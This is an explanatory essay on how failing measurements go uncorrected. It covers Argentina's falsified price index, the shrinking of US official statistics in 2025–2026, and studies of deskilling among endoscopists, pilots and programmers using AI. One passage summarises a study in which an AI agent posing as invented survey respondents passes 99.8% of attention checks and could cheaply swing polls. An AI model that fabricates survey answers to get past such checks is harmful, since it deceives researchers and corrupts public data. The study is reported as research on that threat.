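In INDEC's *Índice de Precios al Consumidor (IPC)* (2016), the new management reports that analysts had been doing very basic checks in spreadsheets or on paper, outside the main computer system. Some calculations had confused pesos per gram with pesos per cubic centimetre. The staff returned to the methods used until 2006 and scheduled the first new release for 15 June. According to Notife's *El Indec estimó que no habrá IPC por ocho meses*, Bevacqua said two years would have been a reasonable time for the work. The IMF (2016) lifted its censure on 9 November.

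### How long correction took

The dismissal of INDEC's price staff in January 2007 was the first sign that outsiders could see. The government acknowledged the failure nine years later, and the IMF confirmed the repair nine years and ten months after the dismissals. Counting from Easter 2006 would add about nine months, but only people inside INDEC could have known about the pressure then.

Very little of the delay came from detecting the problem. Cavallo was publishing a daily index by March 2008, about 14 months after the takeover, and the new government later took eleven months to repair the official index. For more than seven years in between, the people in charge had good evidence available and would not act on it.

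The dismissals gave little advance warning of false statistics, because the statistics went wrong almost at once. They were an accurate warning of something worse if that means a failure lasting at least five years, but a false alarm if it means a permanent loss of the ability to correct.

### Surviving data or the election

The timing suggests that the election ended the manipulation. Independent figures existed for nearly the whole period, the courts sided with the economists in 2013, and the IMF censured Argentina, but the manipulation stopped only when a new government took over. Fixing INDEC had been one of Macri's main promises, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s improved inflation data passes IMF test*. The governing party's record gives little reason to expect that it would have fixed INDEC if it had won.

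The independent data may plausibly have made the promise possible by keeping public attention on the scandal, but this is hard to show. Argentines could tell from buying food every week that prices were rising by more than 8% a year. The online index added a consistent measure of the gap between official and actual inflation. The public would depend far more on such data in other cases, such as when an algorithm ranks patients too low and they can't tell from experience.

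The election probably decided when correction began, and the surviving data and staff probably kept it to under a year. Macri's government had a usable city index within weeks and could call on people who knew how INDEC had worked before 2007. Bevacqua had kept measuring prices in the meantime. Without these data and people, the government would have wanted to fix the index just as much but would have had much less to work with. Testing this explanation would require a case in which a reforming government inherited neither the data nor the staff.

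### The outdated basket, 2025 and 2026

INDEC is now in a new dispute, and this one does involve drift. It still weights the index by what households bought in 2004 and 2005, although it has a spending survey from 2017–18. The old basket gives too little weight to services and utilities, whose prices have risen the most. In an invented example where services rise by 50% and goods by 25%, measured inflation is 32.5% if services make up 30% of the basket and 35% if they make up 40%. If goods rose faster than services, the old basket would exaggerate inflation.

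In April 2025 the Observatorio Universitario de Economía (2025), at a provincial university, used the newer survey to recalculate the basket behind the poverty figures. That September a committee of deputies took up a request that the government explain its plans for the update (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación, *Orden del Día Nº 1054*, 2025). El Destape's *Cuál fue la inflación real con el índice actualizado* (2026) reported that INDEC had an updated index ready, but President Javier Milei's government postponed it. In August 2026 INDEC workers complained that the government had blocked the index for 184 days (El Ancasti, *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno por frenar el nuevo cálculo*).

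The error is much smaller than the old one. El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado* reports an estimate by the consultancy Qualy that prices had risen 344.3% since December 2023 by the postponed method, 15.5 percentage points more than by the official index. That puts the price level only 3.6% higher, compared with about 48% in Cavallo's data. A recalculation with a basket updated to 2026 gives annual inflation of 36.2% instead of 33.4%, according to Núñez's *Inflación* (2026).

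Consultancies and universities can openly publish these recalculations, which draw partly on INDEC's own survey, so the first warning sign is not visible here as it was in 2011. The dispute looks more like the third sign, a reform that fails before adoption, but a delay of less than a year is too short to count as repeated failure.

In 2025 a higher court upheld Moreno's conviction over the earlier episode, but in September 2026 judges ordered a review of whether too much time had passed for the conviction to stand (Cappiello 2026, *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena*).

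### Facts for comparison, 2007 to 2016

| | Argentina's price index |
|---|---|
| Sign visible | Independent data became scarcer |
| When | January 2007 inside INDEC; February 2011 for private economists |
| Who held the data | Consultancies, some provinces and Buenos Aires City, and Cavallo's project abroad |
| Time until acknowledgement | Nine years |
| Correction | Yes, by November 2016 |

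## United States official statistics, 2025 to 2026: less data and fewer people to collect it

Official data in the United States have been getting scarcer for years, and politics is only one of the reasons. Nobody has shown that the main economic figures are false. In Argentina, by contrast, the figures went wrong almost as soon as the government interfered with a single index. Because the US case is still unfolding, people can say now what evidence would prove the warning right or wrong.

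The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the consumer price index and a monthly jobs report, which combines two surveys. The Census Bureau carries out the household survey for BLS, contacting about 60,000 households a month. This survey produces the unemployment rate. The payroll survey collects employment counts from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to Manning and Mance in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*.

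Both agencies belong to the executive branch, and voters judge presidents partly by the figures. The figures count as independent measurements only because career statisticians compile them and federal rules give those statisticians some autonomy from their political superiors.

### Staff fell much faster than budgets

The best overview comes from a team at the American Statistical Association. Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, compare staff numbers at the end of September 2024 with those in mid-2026:

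| Agency | Staff, 2024 | Staff, 2026 | Change | Budget after inflation, 2009 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20.5% | −20.5% |
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19.3% | −8.7% (regular surveys only) |
| Agricultural statistics | 800 | 484 | −39.5% | −24.4% (surveys only) |
| Education statistics | about 100 | 12 | −88% | −10.2% |

BLS lost a fifth of its purchasing power over 17 years, and then a fifth of its staff in less than two years. The staff left because of government-wide measures: buyouts, layoffs, an order to return to the office, and the dismissal of new employees on probation. Congress did not cause these staff losses. The administration asked for an 8% cut to the bureau's 2026 budget, but Congress raised it by 0.6%, which was a cut of about 2% after inflation. The administration wanted a smaller government, and agencies that produce no statistics also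 lost staff, so the cuts at BLS are weak evidence that anyone was trying to suppress its data.

The cuts to the education agency look more targeted. In March 2025 the administration dismissed all but three of its staff. The Department of Education and the White House budget office later agreed that the agency would spend $154 million of the $315 million Congress had appropriated for 2025. The association tracks 74 of the agency's studies and data tools, of which 25 are inactive and 9 continue in reduced form. The inactive ones include surveys of teachers, school crime and adults' skills.

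The losses are milder elsewhere. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates GDP, no longer regularly produces four specialised accounts, including those for tourism and small business, but it has launched new tools and statistics. The energy agency is moving one survey from every four years to every year. By mid-2026, seven of the 13 main statistical agencies were hiring again. Pierson and colleagues credit the agencies with "remarkable resilience" because most releases still come out on time.

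### Fewer people answer

From October 2015 to September 2025, the household survey's response rate fell from 87% to 69% and the payroll survey's from 62% to 42%, according to *Federal Statistics* (2026), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Nearly all of this decline happened before the present administration took office, as the rates were already 69.7% and 43.5% in spring 2024, according to *The Daily Dish*, the newsletter of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank. The response rate for the survey of job openings fell even further, from 68% to 33% in ten years. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* cites research that dates the decline in several major surveys to before 2015, though it also finds that response rates for some business surveys have levelled off.

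Fewer responses make an estimate less precise. A sample of 60,000 households yields 52,200 interviews at an 87% response rate and 41,400 at 69%, which widens the margin of error by about 12% if nothing else changes.

Nonresponse bias can be worse, because a larger sample doesn't remove it. The bias equals the share of people who don't answer, multiplied by the difference between those who answer and those who don't. Suppose unemployment is 4% among people who answer and 5% among people who don't. At 87% response, the true rate is 4.13%, so the survey's estimate of 4% is 0.13 percentage points too low. At 69% response, the estimate is 0.31 points too low. But if unemployment is the same in both groups, the survey is unbiased at any response rate.

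BLS warns that response rates are a poor guide to this kind of bias. The studies that GAO reviewed found little of it in the unemployment rate, but they did not cover the years after 2021. BLS has estimated the bias in the payroll survey every year but has not published the results because it had trouble matching survey answers to employers' administrative records. A low response rate is therefore good evidence that data have become harder to collect, but much weaker evidence that the data are wrong.

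GAO also reports that BLS met its accuracy goals for the jobs report from 2020 to 2025, but BLS loosened one of those goals in April 2025. The household survey previously had to be precise enough to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate. BLS raised this to 0.3 points because it expected falling response rates to make the old standard hard to meet. BLS was open about the change, but anyone who tracks only whether the bureau meets its goals will miss the loss of precision.

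### Prices and rents that nobody collected

When BLS can't collect a price for the consumer price index, it imputes one, or estimates it from other prices. It prefers to use prices for the same item in the same area, which BLS's *Imputation* calls home cell imputation. If there are too few of those, it widens the search to other items or areas, which is called different-cell imputation. Different-cell imputation accounted for 9% of imputed prices in February 2025, 32% in July and 36% in August, the highest share since at least 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). These are shares of imputed prices, not of all prices in the index.

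*Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter* finds that missing answers in the BLS housing survey, which collects data on rents, have increased since 2000 and now make up about 40% of observations.

The government shutdown of autumn 2025 left permanent gaps in the data. Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026) notes that the household survey for October never took place. BLS also collected no data on consumer spending in October or November. One version of the price index needs spending weights for every month, so BLS is using September's weights for October and December's for November.

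One month of missing data can distort an index for much longer. BLS checks the rent of each group of homes every six months and takes the sixth root of the change to get a monthly rate. If a group's rents rise by 3% in six months, the monthly rise is 1.03^(1/6) − 1, or 0.49%. In October 2025 BLS had no new rent data and treated rents as unchanged, so the index showed no increase. In this example, the index would stay about half a percent too low until BLS checked the same group again in April 2026.

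BLS later tested four other ways of filling the gap. All of them produced higher rent inflation than the published figures, according to Graham's *April Housing Inflation Data Fills in The Dots That Went Missing*. The clearest difference from Argentina is that BLS published this evidence against its own number, while INDEC never published corrected figures for the false years.

### The commissioner's dismissal and the disputes of 2026

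On 1 August 2025, BLS reported weak job growth for July and large downward revisions to earlier months. Hours later, President Donald Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer. Trump wrote that the numbers "were RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad" (Zapler, 2026, *Trump escalates war on federal data*). He offered no evidence for this claim (Mutikani, 2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

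BLS routinely revises its job estimates. Some employers answer its survey late, and it adds their answers over the next two months. Once a year it also checks its job count against unemployment insurance records, which cover about 97% of jobs. BLS first estimated job growth for July 2023, when Joe Biden was president, at 187,000, then revised it to 157,000, 236,000, 184,000 and finally 148,000.

Complaints about reliability had some basis. The annual revision lowered the job count for March 2025 by 0.5%, a larger change than BLS aims for. Federal Reserve economist Decker (2026) finds that revisions to the payroll survey are usually small but have grown in recent years. These revisions are a good reason to improve the survey, but they aren't evidence that anyone tampered with it.

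The dismissal weakens the bureau's independence even if nobody has altered a figure, because officials who can lose their jobs over a bad number are being judged by that number. The dismissal may also have reduced public trust, though the timing is only suggestive. *The Nation's Data at Risk* (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025) describes polls in which the share of adults who tend to trust federal statistics fell from 57% in June 2025 to 55% in August and 52% in September.

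BLS had no permanent head for a year, until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto in August 2026. He is a career economist who had joined the bureau in 2015, so his appointment is some evidence that the government is not trying to control the figures.

By then the disputes had spread to other agencies. In June the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned some methods the bureau uses to protect respondents' privacy, such as adding random noise to published data. In August the department deleted its scientific integrity policy's ban on political interference, according to Wang (2026), in *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The Census Bureau report had no named authors and found that 24,000 noncitizens voted in 2020. Zapler says the team behind it included officials with ties to a Trump-linked institute.

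Zapler also describes the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's plan to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workers. The commission has used this data to investigate discrimination for 60 years. The Department of Homeland Security has stopped regularly publishing full figures on immigration enforcement. In November, political appointees pushed out the head of the office that runs the country's largest demographic survey, according to *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader* (Schneider, 2026), which relies partly on an unnamed insider.

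The administration denies interfering. A White House spokesman told Axios that it wants accurate and timely data but won't waste money on "ideological pet projects". A Trump-appointed commissioner said the workforce figures burdened employers and encouraged discrimination against white workers. In 2025 the Labor and Commerce departments abolished three expert committees that had advised BLS, saying they had fulfilled their purpose. But BLS officials told GAO this left gaps in the advice they get.

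Critics suspect a different motive. *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, from the left-leaning think tank Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, argues that having fewer statisticians may hide the harm done by cuts to food aid and health coverage. That harm would be just as hard to see if the staff cuts were only meant to save money, so the argument doesn't depend on intent. The administration's point about burden is reasonable for some surveys, but it doesn't explain why a department would delete a rule against political interference, since that rule puts no burden on employers.

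BLS continues to publish bad news. On 4 December 2026, sixteen months after McEntarfer's dismissal, it reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. It also revised the two previous months down by a total of 78,000 jobs (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026).

### Telling the causes apart

Political interference, budget cuts and people's unwillingness to answer can all leave the same gap in a table of data. Their timing differs, however, and so do some of their traces:

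| Cause | Visible since | What points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to answer | Before 2015 | Response falls in many surveys, under governments of both parties |
| Budget cuts | About 2009 | Agencies drop detail and delay new methods as their purchasing power falls |
| Political interference | 2025 | Officials lose their posts over results, or data end although Congress has paid for them |

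The causes also make one another worse. The Census Bureau says that it now has to make more contacts to get the interviews it needs, and that labour and travel cost more (Newsroom America, *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey*, 2026). The same budget therefore buys fewer answers each year. The causes are even harder to separate in farm data. Response to a survey of farmers' planting plans fell from 44% to 38% in one year. The official in charge blamed a lack of trust between farmers and the agency, but the agency had also lost two fifths of its staff.

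In Britain, survey response fell sharply without any such attack on the statistics agency. The Labour Force Survey, the counterpart of the American household survey, had about 84,000 responses in the last quarter of 2019 and about 44,000 in the third quarter of 2023, according to figures in Shaping Tomorrow. The number had recovered to almost 78,000 by the end of 2025. The Office for National Statistics still labels the results "in development", tells users to consult tax and benefit records as well, and aims to move to a redesigned survey in 2027.

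The recovery shows that an agency can lose nearly half its responses, admit it and recover most of them. The collapse was not a sign of political interference. The recovery doesn't show that Britons have become more willing to answer, though, because an office can also get more responses by contacting more households.

### Survey answers written by AI

A newer problem for online surveys is that the respondent may not be a person. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, demonstrated this in a 2025 PNAS paper, *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*. Westwood built an AI agent that takes on an invented person's age, education and other traits, remembers its earlier answers, and writes in a style that suits its supposed education. Researchers usually catch bots and careless respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction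 to pick a particular answer. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of such checks.

Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change who was ahead in each of seven national polls before the 2024 presidential election. The study does not measure how many survey answers already come from AI.

The American household survey is fairly well protected from fake households for now, because the Census Bureau chooses the addresses and an interviewer usually visits in the first month. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to add an online option in 2027, partly to raise response rates, and are studying whether to pay participants. Once the form is online, a selected household could let an AI agent fill it in. Online surveys that anyone can join are far more exposed, and they are among the cheapest substitutes for official data.

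### Whether private data could replace official surveys

Payroll companies quickly know how many people their clients employ, and some of the experts GAO interviewed suggested using these records to supplement the payroll survey. Replacing the survey would be much harder, because a payroll company's clients are not a random sample of employers, and private measures often rely on official counts to correct for this.

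Suppose a payroll company sees jobs grow by 2% at large firms and not at all at small ones. If official counts show that each group employs half of all workers, national growth is 1%. If small firms now employ 60% of workers, it is 0.8%. The company can't tell from its own clients which figure is right. It could use old official counts for a few years, but its estimates would get worse as the economy changed.

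Cavallo's online price index also depended on official data, because it used INDEC's weights. Prices are also unusually easy for outsiders to observe, whereas no website lists who is out of work and looking for a job. GAO also warns that private data would disappear if the company supplying them went out of business. Private data seem good enough to reveal a large falsification, at least for some years, but not to replace the surveys.

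### What would count as a false alarm

Only a few of these measures are regular enough to serve as indicators. The household survey's response rate is published monthly, as are staff counts for five of the statistical agencies, which the federal personnel office has released since January 2026. BLS has been reporting imputation shares along with its price index. The yearly check of the payroll survey against insurance records comes closest to measuring error, but it is a lagging indicator. Dismissals and rule changes are better evidence of interference than any of these, but they are too rare and too varied to form a series. Counts of lost data depend on who counts. Zapler cites a tracker, run by former government data scientists, that lists 38 datasets eliminated since Trump returned to office and hundreds more altered or disrupted.

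One could test the warning in August 2030, five years after McEntarfer's dismissal. It would be a false alarm if, by then, the yearly corrections to the payroll survey had averaged less than 0.4% (the BLS goal in 2025), published studies had found little bias in the unemployment rate, and BLS was still releasing figures unfavorable to the government of the day. The warning would be right if important figures had turned out to be wrong and stayed uncorrected, or if nobody had the data to check them any more. State agencies collect the insurance records, so a federal government that wanted to falsify the job count would have trouble making it match those records. Low response rates alone should not settle the matter, since response rates were falling long before the warning.

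### Facts for comparison, 2025 to 2026

| | United States official statistics |
|---|---|
| Sign visible | Independent data became scarcer |
| When | Response rates from before 2015; staff losses and dismissals from early 2025 |
| Who held the data | BLS, the Census Bureau and other federal agencies; the states for unemployment insurance records |
| Time until acknowledgement | Not applicable so far: agencies report the falling response openly, and nobody has shown that the main figures are false |
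| Correction | Partial by December 2026: some hiring and a career economist at the head of BLS, but response rates have not recovered |

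## Endoscopists and airline pilots: whether people can still do the delegated task

The second warning sign is that fewer people can do a delegated task well enough to judge the machine's work. Endoscopists and airline pilots are good test cases because they have handed only part of their work to machines, so researchers can still see how well they do it unaided.

### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

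In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were in a trial that turned the system on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors still did many examinations without it.

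Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the roughly three months before its introduction with those done without it in the roughly three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the system. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

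| Examinations | Number | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these are so rare that the study could have missed an increase or decrease of nearly half.

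### Other explanations for the fall

The comparison between the earlier and later periods wasn't randomised, and other things also changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and their diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show, since the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of those examined without AI. Busier doctors might also have hurried, although their total workload may not have risen much because the screening examinations had stopped. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

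The last row of the table doesn't fit easily with the deskilling explanation. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier. A decline in their skill should matter less when a machine is pointing out growths, so a lower rate in both kinds of examination could mean that the patients had changed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that AI may help less than earlier trials implied, because doctors in those trials may have been doing worse than usual whenever the AI was off. The data can't show which explanation is right, because the difference between 25.3% and either of the other rates could be due to chance.

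The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls. Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, but the rate fell at all four centres.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

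### The Norwegian trial

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

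| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the beginning. The less experienced doctors did better while they had AI, but most of their apparent gain after they stopped using it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

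This doesn't contradict the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. A doctor used to AI help might look less carefully on a day without it, then start looking carefully again once it is removed altogether, which would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of skill.

The trial could also have missed a real decline. It excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, and its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall in detection from 28.3% to about 23%. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which the Norwegian team discusses, also found no decline in detection without AI, although the doctors may have been improving over those years for other reasons. This evidence makes a temporary fall in unaided detection plausible, but nobody has shown a lasting one.

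### What pilots forget

Aviation offers better evidence about which parts of a job people forget. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots could still steer well. With both the autopilot and the display that tells a pilot which way to steer turned off, they strayed from only 1 of 48 assigned courses during arrival. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way.

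The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. When they had no navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the minimum altitude. None of the pilots ever practised this kind of navigation.

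The researchers also secretly turned off the cockpit's fault warnings and fed the pilots false readings. Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't find out what. When one altimeter was faulty, the five pilots who never checked the other altimeters all strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew on until the stall warning went off.

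This is discouraging for correcting proxy drift, because recognising that a metric has drifted is more like diagnosing a faulty altimeter than holding a course. Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, so actively following what the automation does may help to preserve the skill. This is weak evidence, because it is a correlation among only 16 pilots.

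They tested each pilot only once, so their results can't show how much better the pilots used to be. In a 1971 experiment that partly fills this gap, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but they had forgotten much of the procedure.

### What the regulator knew, and what the rules require

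The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, could not tell how common the problem was. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew manually, though it estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time. In January 2013 the FAA had encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, but it never found out whether they did.

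The same report cites a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that scored pilots' manual flying out of 5, where a 4 meant meeting the FAA's standard. Average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for take-offs.

In 2013 the FAA published a training rule meant to strengthen both manual flying and the monitoring of automation, but airlines did not have to comply until 2019. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, the rule requires airlines to include monitoring in simulator sessions but doesn't require them to grade pilots on it. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that is still active, covers both skills in more detail, but only as guidance and recommended practice. *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* (Werfelman, 2022) reported that the draft circular suggested more opportunities for manual flying.

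### Skills that programmers never acquired

The pilots and endoscopists had learned their work before they delegated part of it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people who were still learning. They gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

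The programmers who had AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, and were not significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without, a slightly larger gap. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one, and had to fix them on their own.

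Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the AI. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts may already have been more skilled or more motivated.

The experiment lasted about an hour and covered one software library, so it is weak evidence about effects over a career. It used GPT-4o, a far weaker model than those of late 2026. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do the whole task to impair learning at least as much, which could also affect whether AI researchers understand AI-written code.

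Learning a skill for the first time is probably harder than recovering one that has become rusty. An endoscopist with 27 years' experience, the average in the Polish study, may recover with practice, but a beginner who has always had AI needs a teacher. If a profession stops training beginners properly, its overall ability may therefore decline only slightly until its older members retire.

### Headcount, unaided performance and retraining time

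"Can people still do the task?" could refer to how many people are qualified, how well they perform without the machine, or how fast they could regain the skill. The evidence on each is uneven:

| | Endoscopists | Pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Number qualified | The same 19 before and after in Poland | All 16 in the simulator |
| Unaided performance | 28.4%, then 22.4%, in Poland | 1 of 16 navigated without a significant error |
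| Retraining time | Not measured, though the Norwegian trial found no lasting loss | Not measured |

The number of licensed people is the easiest measure to find and the least informative. A licence mostly shows what someone could do when they earned it. Employers still need licensed people to supervise the machine and take responsibility for the result, but they have less reason to keep them in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that human skill is most valuable where AI reaches its limits, which happens less often as AI improves. When workers who are worse than the AI practise the task, the firm gets less output now but more of the skill it may need later.

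The loss can also go unnoticed in ordinary performance figures. Suppose a hospital's doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations. The hospital then starts using AI in 80% of examinations. The detection rate is 30% with AI, but the rate without it falls to 22%. The overall rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 22% = 28.4%, slightly higher than before, even though the doctors' unaided rate has fallen by about a fifth.

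To see the decline, the hospital has to record many unaided examinations separately. Reliably detecting a fall from 28% to 22% takes about 800 examinations before and 800 after. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 each in the first three months, and at that rate one doctor would need almost five years to do 800. The measure can therefore work for a group of hospitals but hardly for an individual doctor.

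It can also be hard to ensure that people work unaided. In an early trial run of the programming experiment, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next run, about a quarter did so despite an explicit warning.

Retraining time is the least studied of the three, and it determines how serious a loss of skill is. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models lost skill as a penalty for giving up AI that grows the longer people have used it. On this view, the second warning sign contributes to the fourth, the rising penalty for leaving. In the model, two populations with the same average skill and AI use can end up in opposite states, depending on how much of the skill belongs to people who still work without AI. Average skill alone would therefore be a poor guide to whether a profession could go back to working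 without AI.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) is much gloomier. It concludes that a society that delegated a task for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, because in its model people relearn in proportion to the skill they still have. If skill grew each month by 10% of its current level, for example, someone at half their old level would recover in about seven months, while someone at 1% would need four years. But every endoscopist started with no skill, and according to research cited by the Norwegian team, it takes some 300 to 550 colonoscopies to reach an adequate detection rate. So the model seems believable only for a skill that nobody is left to teach.

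Kim, Lee and colleagues call this kind of dependence "AI lock-in" in their 2026 paper *Position* and argue that it is already in progress. They worry that people who rely too heavily on AI lose the ability to function without it, which leaves them helpless if it becomes unavailable or compromised. They support the argument with scenarios. The process they describe is close to Clarke's dependency mechanism. The studies of endoscopists and pilots are consistent with an early stage of lock-in, but none shows people who could no longer go back to doing the task themselves.

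### Whether losing a skill matters if the machine is reliable

Calculators have made most people worse at mental arithmetic, but this has done little harm. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) mostly warns about lost abilities, but it acknowledges that people can stop learning obsolete techniques without serious loss. So if AI becomes as dependable as a calculator, it may not matter that doctors can't match it unaided.

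This is right about arithmetic. A sum has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the calculator, and anyone who doubts the result can check it on another calculator. For other tasks, *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) considers how likely the AI is to fail, how long the failure would last, and how important and urgent the task is. A hospital can usually postpone a routine colonoscopy until its polyp detector is working again, but a flight crew with false airspeed readings has to respond right away.

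Those questions are about breakdowns, but proxy drift can also happen when a machine works reliably toward the wrong target. The adenoma detection rate is a proxy for preventing cancer. Pedersen and colleagues mention a criticism that AI only helps doctors find tiny growths with very little potential to become cancer. If that is true, a hospital could raise its detection rate without preventing many cancers, even though the machine worked as intended. A second machine built for the same target would give the same results, so it wouldn't reveal the problem. To notice it, the hospital would need doctors who can judge which growths matter, or records of which patients later developed cancer.

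Losing a skill therefore endangers correction only when people have no other way to check results against the aim, or when the other way takes so long that much of the harm is done first. Cancer records, for example, may take years to reveal a problem that a good endoscopist could spot within weeks.

Not everyone needs to keep the skill, but at least one designated person does. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* warns of chains in which each person assumes that somebody else still understands the work. The usual proposal is regular practice without AI. In the model of *The enrichment paradox*, when AI is highly capable, doing 20% of tasks without it preserves 92% more ability than always using it. But the doctors in the Polish study still did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, so if AI caused the fall in detection, even that much practice did not prevent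 it.

### Facts for comparison, endoscopists and pilots

| | Polish endoscopists | American airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Sign visible | Possibly fewer people able to do the task: unaided detection fell | Fewer people able to do the task: weak navigation and fault diagnosis |
| When | Between late 2021 and March 2022 | In tests published in 2010 and 2014; the start is unknown |
| Who held the data | The four centres and the researchers | Researchers with simulators; the FAA had no count of manual flying |
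| Time until acknowledgement | About three and a half years, until publication in August 2025, though the cause is still in dispute | Unknown; the FAA alerted airlines in January 2013 |
| Correction | None shown, and the Norwegian trial suggests the effect may be temporary | Partial: a training rule binding since 2019 and guidance from 2022, with no evidence yet that skills have recovered |

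## Judging research by journal impact factor: repeated attempts at reform

Critics have argued for decades against using the journal impact factor to judge researchers, and hundreds of organisations have promised to stop, but many promotion committees still use it. Researchers can still read and judge one another's papers, so the problem is not a lost skill. The case is a good test of the third warning sign, reforms that keep failing, and of whether anyone can say what counts as a failure.

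### An average that hides most papers

A journal's impact factor for 2026 is the number of citations that its papers from 2024 and 2025 received in 2026, divided by the number of those papers. In this invented example, two journals each published 100 papers in those two years:

| Citations per paper in 2026 | Papers in journal A | Papers in journal B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
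| 4 | 15 | 20 |
| 22 | 5 | 0 |
| 29 | 0 | 10 |
| Total citations | 200 | 400 |
| Impact factor | 2.0 | 4.0 |

Journal B has twice the impact factor of Journal A, but ten papers account for 290 of B's 400 citations. Most papers in either journal have one citation or none. In a random pairing of one paper from each, the paper from B has more citations 41% of the time, the paper from A has more 27% of the time, and otherwise they tie. *Citation Statistics* (2009) calls using impact factors to compare individual papers or people a more insidious misuse than using them to rank journals.

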